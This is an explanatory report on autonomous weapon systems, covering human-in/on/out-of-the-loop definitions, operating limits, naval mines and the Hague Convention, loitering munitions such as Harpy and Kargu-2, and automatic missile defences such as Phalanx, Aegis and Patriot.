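# Intentional removal of human control from autonomous weapon systems: arguments, designs and safeguards

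## What it means to take the human out of a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Naval mines worked this way before computers existed. Some guns that defend warships against missiles also do, as do some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle an area until they find a target and destroy themselves in the attack. The designers of these weapons deliberately left out the person who would otherwise have checked each target and approved the attack, usually because a person would have been too slow or because they could not count on a radio link to the weapon. US policy does not prohibit such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), while about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban.

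Sources disagree on whether such weapons exist yet. The Congressional Research Service describes them as not yet in widespread development. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats them as already in use and lists mines, certain loitering munitions, close-in defence guns and the systems that shoot down rockets aimed at vehicles. Most of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. The Red Cross counts any weapon that attacks when its sensors detect something matching a general target profile, however crude the mechanism. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this kind, does not cover mines.

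### The steps of an attack

Weapons are easier to compare when an attack is divided into seven steps: search an area, detect an object, classify it, select it as the target, approve the attack, fire, and assess the result. Machines have long helped with all of them. The table shows who or what performs each step in three typical weapons.

| Step | Guided missile fired at a chosen target | Defence gun in automatic mode, with a supervisor | Free-searching drone |
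|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person, using radar or other sensors | Radar | Drone, inside an area that a person set |
| Detect | Person, using the same sensors | Radar | Drone's sensor |
| Classify | Person | Software, from speed and direction | Software, by comparison with a stored profile |
| Select | Person | Software | Software |
| Approve | Person | Nobody, but the supervisor can stop the gun | Nobody |
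| Fire | Person launches, missile steers itself | Software | Software |
| Assess | Person | Software, with the supervisor watching | A person, later, if at all |

The missile in the first column attacks a target that a person picked, even though it may be technically the most advanced of the three and needs no human input after launch. Scharre (2016) makes the same point in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study of safety rather than law, by comparing two weapons that home in on enemy radar. The American HARM missile flies at a radar that someone has selected, while the Israeli Harpy drone searches a wide area for radars that nobody has selected. Even if the two shared a sensor and a targeting program, they would still differ in whether a person picked the target.

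### In, on and out of the loop

In phrases such as "human in the loop", the "loop" is the process of deciding on an attack, as DiNapoli explains in *The End of the Loop* (2026). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defined three such phrases in a 2015 presentation to UN talks. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but the person can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the person cannot intervene. These categories do not depend on how sophisticated the machine is, and even a device as simple as a mine has no human in its loop.

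The US directive instead counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. The definition expressly includes weapons that operators can override, so the supervised gun in the table is an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Homing missiles are semi-autonomous, even if their seekers find the target only after launch, provided that the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on.

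A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, not a model of tank. This distinction becomes less clear when the tanks move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a person selected them.

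The line between supervised and unsupervised weapons is also blurred, because it depends on how much time a person has to intervene. A driver who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic has, in Scharre's words, "merely the illusion of control", whereas the same wheel in a slow car with an attentive driver is a real safeguard. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, considers whether an off switch on a sentry gun places a human on the loop, and concludes that it does not, because people watch and react so much more slowly than the machine. A better answer is probably that it depends on the engagement. A supervisor who lacks the time to understand what is happening and stop it is out of the loop, even if the manual says otherwise, but one who has that time is on it.

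Officials and writers use these words loosely, so it helps to check what a given speaker means. *Warfare* calls on-the-loop weapons "semi-autonomous", which is not the American usage. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. In the ordinary sense of the phrase, that is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines weapons that engage without further operator input and provides for approving them. The official may have meant only that a person initially decides to use the weapon.

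You cannot always tell a weapon's category from its hardware, because removing the human can be a matter of changing a setting or giving an order as well as of engineering. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as capable of a whole mission with an operator only on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

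### Activation and operating limits

When designers remove the approval step, the human decision moves earlier, to activation. Activation is the last human act before the weapon can attack by itself, such as laying a mine, launching a drone or switching a gun to automatic. Whoever activates the weapon accepts its operating limits, which restrict where and when it can attack, what types of target it can attack and how many attacks it can make.

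The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attack legally begins at that moment, though it acknowledges that views differ. On its view, the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period. But the user cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026).

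How serious it is to remove human control depends almost entirely on the limits set on the weapon's targets, area and operating time. If a ship alone on the open sea allows its gun, for five minutes, to fire at anything small that approaches at several hundred metres a second, the captain can more or less list what might set it off. A drone might instead be allowed to search a square of 50 by 50 kilometres for eight hours and attack anything resembling a missile truck. That square contains 2,500 square kilometres of roads and villages, and the commander's information about them will be out of date before the drone has crossed half of it. The type of target matters as much as the duration. A warship or a military radar will almost certainly still be a lawful target eight hours later, but a soldier may surrender or fall wounded within seconds. This is why the ICRC finds it difficult to envisage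 realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

Others put more trust in the earlier decisions. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues that people control such weapons most effectively when they do so throughout the targeting process. The Congressional Research Service explains that the "human judgment" US policy requires means involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses the weapon, not necessarily manual control of it. Both positions can be right about the gun on the ship, but they do not hold for the drone, because even a careful commander cannot know at launch what will be parked under the trees in the seventh hour.

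The limits also cap the harm when something goes wrong. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for what a weapon could destroy before a person corrects it, given the power of its warheads, its reach, its rate of attack and its ammunition supply. The number of wrong attacks is roughly the rate of attack multiplied by the time it takes someone to stop the weapon, unless the ammunition runs out first. If a faulty weapon attacks once every five seconds and its supervisor needs half a minute to understand the fault and halt it, it makes six wrong attacks. A person who had to approve each attack might well have allowed the first, but would have had a chance to refuse the second. Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably present in all of them.

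### Malfunction and nominal approval

Deliberately removing human control is different from losing it through a malfunction. A homing missile has malfunctioned if it veers off and hits a ship other than the one a person chose, whereas a drone built to search for its own targets is working as designed when it hits a radar nobody knew about that morning. The difference is clearest when an enemy jams a drone's radio link. If a remotely piloted drone then crashes, its operators have lost control by accident, but if its makers programmed it to carry on and find its own target, they decided beforehand that it should attack without an operator. Deliberate removal can also make a malfunction worse, because a weapon built to act alone can repeat an error that an operator would have interrupted.

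It is harder to separate the removal of human control from approval that has become a formality. In such cases a person nominally decides, but software proposes targets faster than anyone can check them. The ICRC does not class such decision-support software as an autonomous weapon system, which is correct under the definitions above because a person still has to agree. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If such a system sent one officer a hypothetical 80 proposals an hour, the officer would have 45 seconds for each.

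Sources disagree on whether officers in that position still decide anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that short decision windows and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own doubts, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". By contrast, Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgment remained central to targeting in the American campaign against Iran that year. These are assertions more than measurements. Figures on how long operators spend on each proposal, and how often they reject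 one, would do much to settle the dispute. Nominal approval matters here mainly as a warning that putting a person back into the loop achieves little if that person has neither the time nor the information to say no.

### Speed, reach and mass

The case for removing the human on grounds of speed is strongest in defence. In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, a Harvard International Review interview, Scharre gives the example of a vehicle under fire from a rocket-propelled grenade. A grenade fired from a few hundred metres away arrives in a second or two. Nobody can detect it, recognise it and approve a response in that time, so a rule requiring approval would in effect forbid defending the crew. The machine, whose target is a munition in flight, doesn't have to judge better than a person, because the alternative is no defence at all. Several missiles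 arriving at once also leave too little time for approval, even if a crew could have dealt with each one separately.

The argument from speed is weaker for attack than for defence. An incoming grenade sets a physical deadline for the defender, whereas speed in attack only gives an advantage over a slower enemy. Military thinkers since the US Air Force colonel John Boyd have held that battle favours the side that observes, orients, decides and acts fastest, and ABC17 News found this idea still being used to explain the appeal of AI. But the enemy can speed up too, which leaves both sides with less time to think and neither ahead.

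The other main justification is reach, because autonomous weapons can operate where the link to a human operator fails. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a drone that needs its operator as tethered. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the link, and an aircraft deep in enemy airspace may have no link at all. Proponents argue that only a weapon that can work alone is usable in such places, and that an army that insists on the link lets its enemy disable its weapons by jamming the signal.

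This is a strong argument for weapons that can fly and steer themselves, but a weaker one for weapons that choose their own targets. A missile sent to a fixed building needs no link, and neither does a drone that locks on to a tank its pilot has already picked. Reach requires the weapon to select the target itself only when the target is mobile or hidden, so that nobody could have selected it before the link was lost.

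A third justification is that there are too few operators to use drones in mass. According to CSIS, a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who approves the strike. At that rate, operating a thousand drones at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people. But most of that labour goes into tasks other than the commander's decision. Software could take over the flying and watching while the commander still approves each strike, at least until one commander is responsible for so many drones that approval becomes nominal again.

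### Unintended engagement and unintended escalation

People debating autonomous weapons often conflate two kinds of harm. An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the commander did not mean to attack. An unintended escalation is a conflict that starts, widens or intensifies without any government deciding that it should. Scharre lists escalation in a crisis among the possible results of an unintended engagement, along with civilian and friendly-fire deaths.

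A hypothetical case shows how an unintended engagement can lead to war. State A is fighting a militia that has captured some missile launchers on an island. It sends a drone to search the surrounding waters for twelve hours and attack any radar of the type that guides those missiles. In the ninth hour, a frigate from state B, a neutral neighbour, comes to help a sinking fishing boat and switches on a radar of the same type. The drone hits the frigate and kills 30 sailors. Because A built the drone and sent it there, B's government concludes that the attack was deliberate and bombs the drone's base. A has no link to the drone and does not yet know what it did, so it sees the bombing as unprovoked and mobilises. Within a few hours the two states are at war, although they had no dispute before the drone's attack.

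Most unintended engagements would not escalate this way. If the drone had hit one of A's own boats, A would have suffered a disaster and held an inquiry. Escalation can also follow a strike on the correct target. If the drone had found the right radar, on the right launcher, an hour after A and the militia agreed a ceasefire, it would have struck the target its commander intended and might have restarted the war.

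## Naval mines and the Harpy drone: weapons that wait for a target

Navies relied on the argument from reach long before drones existed. A crew that lays a mine off an enemy port cannot stay to pick out targets, so the mine has to work without them. The American inventor David Bushnell built the first successful sea mine in 1776 from a wooden keg of gunpowder and a crude contact fuse, according to the National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000). In the Second World War, one ship sank for every 35 mines laid.

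According to the U.S. Navy's *Mine Warfare* (1996), a manual for commanders, mines let the smallest boat sink a capital ship without having to find it, work around the clock once armed, and free patrol ships for other duties. The manual also argues that a ship entering a minefield laid in advance bears full responsibility for its losses, which can only be true if the ship's captain knows about the minefield. Yet it lists as another advantage that the first sign of a mine may be its explosion, and a navy cannot claim both advantages for the same minefield.

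With some naval mines, a crew on shore decides when to fire. The crew tracks a ship and sets off the mine by cable when the ship is close enough. On some models, the crew can switch the mine to automatic, and from then on any ship that triggers its sensors sets it off.

### Contact and influence mines

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. In the classic design, a case of explosive floats below the surface, held by a cable to an anchor, and metal horns stick out of the case. Each horn contains a glass tube of liquid. When a hull breaks the tube, the liquid completes a battery, and the current fires the charge. The mechanism dates from 1866 and detects only collisions, so a trawler sets it off as readily as a destroyer does.

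Influence mines, which became important in the Second World War, explode when a ship comes near. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving hull lowers the pressure of the water beneath it. The mine's sensors measure one or more of these effects, and its circuits check whether the signal is strong enough and lasts long enough. The planner chooses these thresholds and can set them high enough that small fishing boats do not trigger the mine. The planner can also require several sensors to respond within a set period.

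CIMSEC's *Modern Naval Mines* describes an American upgrade with programmable sensors for magnetic, acoustic, seismic and pressure signals. Better sensors narrow the types of ship a mine will attack, but they don't reveal whose side a ship is on. The Navy manual says that once laid, "a mine recognizes no friends". Two tankers from the same shipyard produce much the same signals, whether they carry fuel for the enemy or for a neutral country.

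Planners can also set when a mine is dangerous. The table lists the main settings in the manual and what each means for a ship that nobody intended to attack.

| Setting | How it works | Effect on an unintended target |
|---|---|---|
| Arming delay | A clock keeps the mine inactive for between several minutes and a year | Ships can leave in time if someone warns them; without a warning, safe water becomes dangerous unnoticed |
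| Ship counter | The mine ignores a set number of suitable ships before it fires | Earlier safe crossings prove nothing |
| Sterilization | The mine disables itself after a set time or when its battery runs low | The danger ends, but nobody can see that it has |
| Self-destruction | The mine explodes, or floods and sinks, after a set time or a fault | The danger ends, unless the mine explodes near a ship |

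Ship counters are designed to defeat minesweepers and are not a safeguard, although they can look like one. Minesweepers tow equipment that imitates a ship. A mine with its counter set to five lets four ships pass and explodes under the fifth, so the sweepers have to cover the same water repeatedly. Arming delays serve this purpose too, because mines that become active on different dates replenish a minefield that the enemy has just cleared.

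A delay can still protect people if the side laying the mines announces it. When American aircraft mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong in May 1972, the mines stayed inactive for three days, and President Nixon publicly warned foreign ships to leave. The mines also stayed active for only a limited time, and only one exploded when the US Navy swept them in 1973.

Self-deactivation is a safeguard, but it depends on the equipment and on someone's guess about how long the war will last. The American Mk 56 floods itself if its cable breaks or if it moors too close to the surface. Other navies' mines may lack such devices. According to the manual, moored mines have them "frequently, but not always". A mine that breaks loose without one can float until a ship hits it or seawater corrodes it. If a mine's timer is set for six months and a ceasefire is signed after one month, the mine stays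 dangerous for another five months unless someone removes it.

### CAPTOR

The American CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", extended a mine's reach from metres to kilometres. Aircraft, submarines or ships dropped a capsule that moored itself in deep water. Its passive sonar picked up passing vessels, and its electronics distinguished submarines from surface ships by their sound. When it detected a submarine, the capsule released a Mark 46 torpedo, which homed in on the target with its own sonar. The US Navy kept CAPTOR in service from 1979 to 2001 and planned to use it to obstruct Soviet submarines in the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

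One capsule had a range of about seven kilometres and covered roughly 170 square kilometres of sea. The designers compensated for this reach by limiting the type of target. The torpedo attacked only submerged vessels, according to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*. This is an unusually good limit because it excludes merchant ships and ferries, and hardly any civilians travel by submarine. It does not exclude neutral or American submarines. It is unclear how reliably CAPTOR could tell those from Soviet ones, so the safest course was to keep friendly submarines out of the area.

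The CAPTOR mine searched for, classified and selected its targets as fully as any drone does, but the U.S. Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons would not cover it because the directive excludes mines.

### The Hague Convention of 1907

Diplomats wrote operating limits for mines into a treaty more than a century ago. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had left mines adrift that went on sinking merchant ships after the peace. Hague Convention VIII, whose text the U.S. State Department publishes, opens with three prohibitions in Article I:

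- States may not lay unanchored automatic contact mines unless these become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them.
- They may not lay anchored automatic contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings.
- They may not use torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

In each case the weapon is no longer where its user placed or aimed it. The drafters accepted that mines attack without anyone's approval, and tried to make them harmless once nobody could know where they were. An unanchored mine in a two-knot current drifts less than four kilometres in the hour before it must become harmless. The National Research Council describes drifting mines as banned in 1907, but this overstates the rule, since a drifting mine with a working one-hour timer is legal. Current proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons also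 seek limits on time and area.

The convention sets no fixed limit on how long an anchored mine may remain armed while it stays on its mooring. Under Article III, states at war need only "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless within a limited time, and if they stop watching them, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Article II forbids mining enemy coasts and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a government can comply by stating a second purpose. The convention does not require mines to be able to distinguish warships from passenger liners.

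The convention does not cover influence mines, because its rules on mines apply only to contact mines. Read literally, Article I would apply to CAPTOR's torpedo if it missed, but not to the capsule that launched it.

The treaty also binds its parties only in wars where every belligerent has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, finds that partly for this reason the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. The study still concludes that the treaty influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The drafters treated the treaty as a stopgap. It was to run for seven years at first, and the parties promised to reopen the question six months before that period ended, unless a third peace conference had already settled it. The First World War prevented that conference from meeting.

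### The Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 British warships sailed through the Corfu Channel, the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Allied minesweepers had cleared the channel and the Royal Navy considered it safe. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing the *Saumarez*. Forty-four sailors died. Britain and Albania were not at war, though Albanian guns had fired towards two British cruisers in the same strait that May.

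Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 recently laid German-made moored mines. Albania denied involvement, while Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Britain took the dispute to the UN Security Council and then to the new International Court of Justice, which gave judgment in 1949.

The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because the Albanians watched that coast so closely that they must have known about the minefield, and they had warned nobody. It could not rely on the Hague Convention, which applies only in war, so it based the duty to warn on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity". It also found that Britain's minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty. Albania refused to pay the damages of about £844,000, and the two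 governments did not settle the matter until the 1990s.

A mine carries no record of who activated it. When a person fires a gun at a ship, the crew can usually see where the shot came from, but whoever mined the channel had gone by the time the *Saumarez* arrived. Britain had to decide how to respond without knowing who had attacked it, or whether anyone had meant to attack those particular ships. It sent in minesweepers, then went to court. A government in a more serious crisis might have been less patient, though we can't tell from one case how often that would happen.

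The duty to warn also indirectly restores human control, because a captain who has been told about the mines can decide to stay away, even though nobody at the minefield can spare the ship.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Mines were again a danger to shipping in 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. In August, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command announced that American forces had cleared Iranian mines from the established shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz, as Schuler reported in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft took part in the operation, which lasted four months according to the Jerusalem Post's *US Navy SEALs carried out covert four-month mine-clearing mission in Hormuz*. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted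 mines in and near the lanes.

About 138 vessels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025. On 25 and 26 August 2026, the US military recorded a total of 37 passages under its own arrangements, and other traffic was also far below normal. Mines don't fully explain the drop, since there was also a war and a blockade, and the tanker damaged that week was hit by a projectile. But the episode fits the Navy manual's observation that a minefield can work without a single explosion. The disruption may also be hard to end. Stephen N R (2026) reported in *US cleared Hormuz mines* that Iran could use rockets to lay new mines in the cleared lanes.

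### Harpy, Harop and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles. Before launch, its crew programs in a search area and a library of target radar signals. A booster fires the drone from a canister, typically on a truck, and a small propeller engine takes it to the area, where it circles. Its receiver picks up radio signals without emitting any. When it detects a radar, the software measures features such as the frequency and timing of the pulses and compares them with the library. If they match, the drone dives at the radar and explodes, without anyone approving the attack.

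The argument from reach is stronger here than for most weapons. Radar crews keep their sets off to avoid attack except when they need them, so there may be no target to select at launch. An ordinary anti-radar missile stays in the air for minutes, and a crew can sometimes survive by switching off until it has passed. A Harpy can circle for hours, so the crew must either risk an attack or leave its radar off, which protects the attacker's aircraft just as well as destroying the radar would. Unlike a moored mine, the drone runs out of fuel, so its search ends within hours even if everything else fails.

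The same company's Harop has a camera and a two-way radio link. An operator watches the video, chooses the target and can call off the dive. The operator can also attack a radar that is switched off or a launcher that never transmits. Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian air defences in 2020, which suggests that a loitering munition can do much of the Harpy's job with a person in the loop, at least against an enemy that cannot reliably jam the link. The case for the Harpy's independence is therefore weak except where the link would fail.

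The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy fielded in the 1980s, raised a different problem of reach because its target could move during the long flight. The crew launched it at a ship that somebody had spotted far over the horizon. The missile flew to the expected position and, if necessary, searched for the ship with its own sensors. At a range of 450 kilometres and a speed of about 880 kilometres an hour, the flight took half an hour. A warship sailing at 30 knots can travel about 28 kilometres in that time, so the target could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres, or a larger one if the sighting was old.

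The missile would probably have found the right ship on an empty ocean, but in a busy sea it might have found a freighter or a neutral frigate first, and it sent back no picture for the crew to check. As with other homing missiles, whether it counted as autonomous depended on whether the crew could expect only the intended ship to be in the search area. The Navy never fired one in combat and withdrew the type in the 1990s. Both doubts about what it would hit and the disappearance of the Soviet fleet it was built to fight counted against it, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

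### Is "radars only" a sufficient safeguard?

A Harpy cannot mistake a school bus for a radar, because a bus does not transmit radar pulses. A good library of radar signals should also exclude most airport, weather and ships' navigation radars, whose signals differ from those of a missile battery. This target class is much narrower than that of a drone that has to recognise people or vehicles by their appearance, and the Harpy can check for it fairly reliably.

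But the signal identifies a model of radar, not its owner. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how one air-defence system changed hands during the civil war there. The United Arab Emirates had supplied Russian-made Pantsir systems to the forces of Khalifa Haftar, who were fighting the government in Tripoli. In May 2020 the government's side captured one, which was then moved to Mitiga airport in Tripoli under Turkish protection. Suppose the government had then sent Harpys to hunt for Haftar's Pantsirs in an area that included the city. If someone at the airport had switched on the captured system's radar, the drones could have attacked their own side.

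A radar signal also gives no information about the radar's surroundings. The Panel also reported that Turkey had installed Hawk anti-aircraft missiles to defend the airports at Tripoli and Misrata. A Harpy would dive at a Hawk radar whether the radar stood in open desert or next to a terminal full of passengers. A person watching video might at least see the terminal. An enemy who understands this can unlawfully place a radar beside a hospital, and the drone would still attack it.

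A narrow target class is enough only when the area and the time are narrow too. "Radars only" is a good rule if the commander knows that no neutral or friendly force has such a radar within the search area, that no civilians are near the likely sites, and that this will stay true until the drone runs out of fuel. A commander may be able to know all of that over a stretch of front line in a long war, but not over a city or a strait with several navies in it. CAPTOR had an easier task, because submarines operate away from hospitals and other civilian sites.

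### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Panel's report is better known for another passage, about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. Many readers took this passage as the first record of an autonomous weapon hunting people. According to the Panel, during the Tripoli government's offensive in 2020, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Panel added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

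The "or" in this passage means that ordinary remotely piloted drones may have made any or all of the attacks. The Panel also wrote that the targets were "remotely engaged", which sounds more like the work of an operator. The statement about programming describes what the weapon could do, and according to an article from The Verge reprinted in the ICRC casebook, a person can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any particular attack by a Kargu-2.

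It is also unclear whether anyone died. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that the experts implied there had been deaths, while the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, called it a "possible use" and noted that the report does not say so for certain. The article in The Verge quoted the Panel as writing that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result. In the Panel's report, that sentence follows one about the Pantsir systems and most naturally refers to them.

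The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. STM had an obvious interest in saying so. The Panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and it held Turkey responsible for sending the drones. It had to show that they had reached Libya, but not which mode anyone had used. Data from a recovered drone or testimony from its operators could settle which mode was used.

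If a Kargu-2 did attack retreating soldiers on its own, it went much further than a Harpy does. Soldiers emit no signal that a weapon can match against a library, and they can surrender.

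## Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot: automatic fire against missiles

Weapons that shoot down missiles don't raise the hardest questions about weapons that target soldiers, because a missile cannot surrender and has nobody on board. They are also the main test of the argument from speed. Several have been in service since the 1980s, long enough to show how their safeguards perform in war. Their worst failures happened when crewed aircraft were mistaken for missiles.

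### The time budget

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the waves, because a ship's radar cannot detect anything below the horizon. The distance in kilometres at which such a missile first comes into view is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. If the antenna is 16 metres above the water and the missile 4 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 290 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that in 85 seconds. One flying at 850 metres a second needs 29.

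The crew cannot use all of this time. The radar has to confirm that an echo is a real object and work out its course, the software has to classify it, and the launcher has to respond. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, use a reaction time of 10 seconds in a worked example. The interceptor must then reach the missile while it is still a safe distance away. The table below treats the 10 seconds as time used by the machine. It also assumes that the interceptor averages 850 metres a second and hits the missile 5 kilometres from the ship.

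| | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to 5 km from the ship | 68 s | 23 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 6 s | 6 s |
| Detection, classification and launch | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person | 52 s | 7 s |

A trained officer with 52 seconds can look at the track, consult a colleague and decide. Seven seconds is enough to press a button the officer already expected to press. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, the officer has less than two seconds for each.

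A second attempt takes more time. Against the slower missile, the ship could fire, take two seconds to see whether the interceptor had missed, and fire again, while still leaving a person about 41 seconds to approve the first shot. Against the faster one, the first interceptor would have to leave the ship less than two seconds after detection, which is impossible with a 10-second reaction time, even without human approval. The ship would have to fire both interceptors at once.

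These results depend as much on the radar's position as on the missile's speed. Doubling the antenna's height to 32 metres adds only about 7 kilometres of detection range, or eight seconds of warning against the faster missile. A radar aircraft circling 8,000 metres above the ship could in principle detect the same missile more than 370 kilometres away, about seven minutes before impact. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for a ship on its own. A navy that can keep such an aircraft overhead, with a working data link, regains some of the time it needs for a human decision.

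### How the three systems select and fire

Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. Its search radar scans the surroundings, and its computer discards objects that are not approaching or whose speed falls outside set limits. A second radar tracks the most urgent remaining target, and the gun opens fire. The radar then follows both the bullets and the missile, and the computer corrects the aim until the bullets hit. According to the U.S. Navy, no other close-in weapon in service can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill by itself. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* adds that the mounting also determines when to cease fire, and that many similar weapons split these functions among separate systems.

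The crew can require an operator to approve firing, but that makes little sense once the missile is close. If the gun opens fire at 2 kilometres, the slower missile in the table is seven seconds from the ship and the faster one is less than two and a half seconds away. In practice, the human decision is whether to switch on the automatic mode.

Phalanx identifies targets mainly by how they move, which led to a friendly-fire incident in February 1991. During an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. The gun's short range and small magazine limited the damage.

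Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, connects a powerful radar to computers and long-range missiles. Bath (2020) distinguishes self-defence, in which a ship protects itself, from area defence, in which it protects others. Aegis does both, which makes its task harder than that of Phalanx, because an object that threatens another ship may not be flying towards the ship that fires.

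In manual mode, an Aegis operator orders each engagement. In semi-automatic modes, the software prepares the engagement and a person approves it. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at any track that matches rules the crew set in advance, unless someone intervenes. A hypothetical rule covers anything flying below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second that is heading for the ship and does not identify itself as friendly. Crews can switch rules on and off separately, so a ship can respond automatically to sea-skimming missiles from the north and manually to everything else. A separate switch blocks all launches.

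Good preset rules let officers make judgments at a calmer time. They can debate a speed limit in advance, which they cannot do with seven seconds left. But they have to guess what will happen, including which friendly aircraft will return late, low or damaged.

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A battery has a radar, a control van and several launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. The computer classifies each tracked object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers a friend-or-foe signal. According to MIT Technology Review, the screen displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so operators see the classification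 first and have to look for the evidence behind it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, little else would have been at that altitude, and a mistaken launch would hardly have mattered. Patriot works in lower airspace, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because such engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to approve each step.

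Hawley's main complaint about the design is that the automatic mode gives the crew few chances to influence the engagement short of stopping it.

### Safeguards against shooting the wrong object

All three systems rely on several layers of protection, which work in different ways and depend on different things.

| Safeguard | How it works | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on speed, heading and altitude | The software fires only at objects that move like a missile | An aircraft descending towards the weapon can move like one for a while |
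| Friend-or-foe signals | The weapon sends a coded radio challenge and the aircraft's transponder replies | A broken transponder or missing codes make a friend look like an enemy |
| Firing sectors and return corridors | The weapon may not fire in some directions, and pilots return along agreed routes | Route planners may not know where the batteries are |
| Weapon-control orders | Under "weapons free" crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at identified enemies, and under "weapons hold" only on a direct order or in self-defence | Crews may mistake a friend for an attacker and fire in self-defence |
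| Hold fire and cease fire | "Hold fire" stops an engagement and, where possible, destroys missiles already in flight; "cease fire" only stops new launches | Somebody must notice the error and reach the crew in time |

A friend-or-foe signal can identify a friendly aircraft but not a hostile one, because a friendly aircraft that is damaged or has the wrong codes fails to send a valid signal, and so does an enemy missile.

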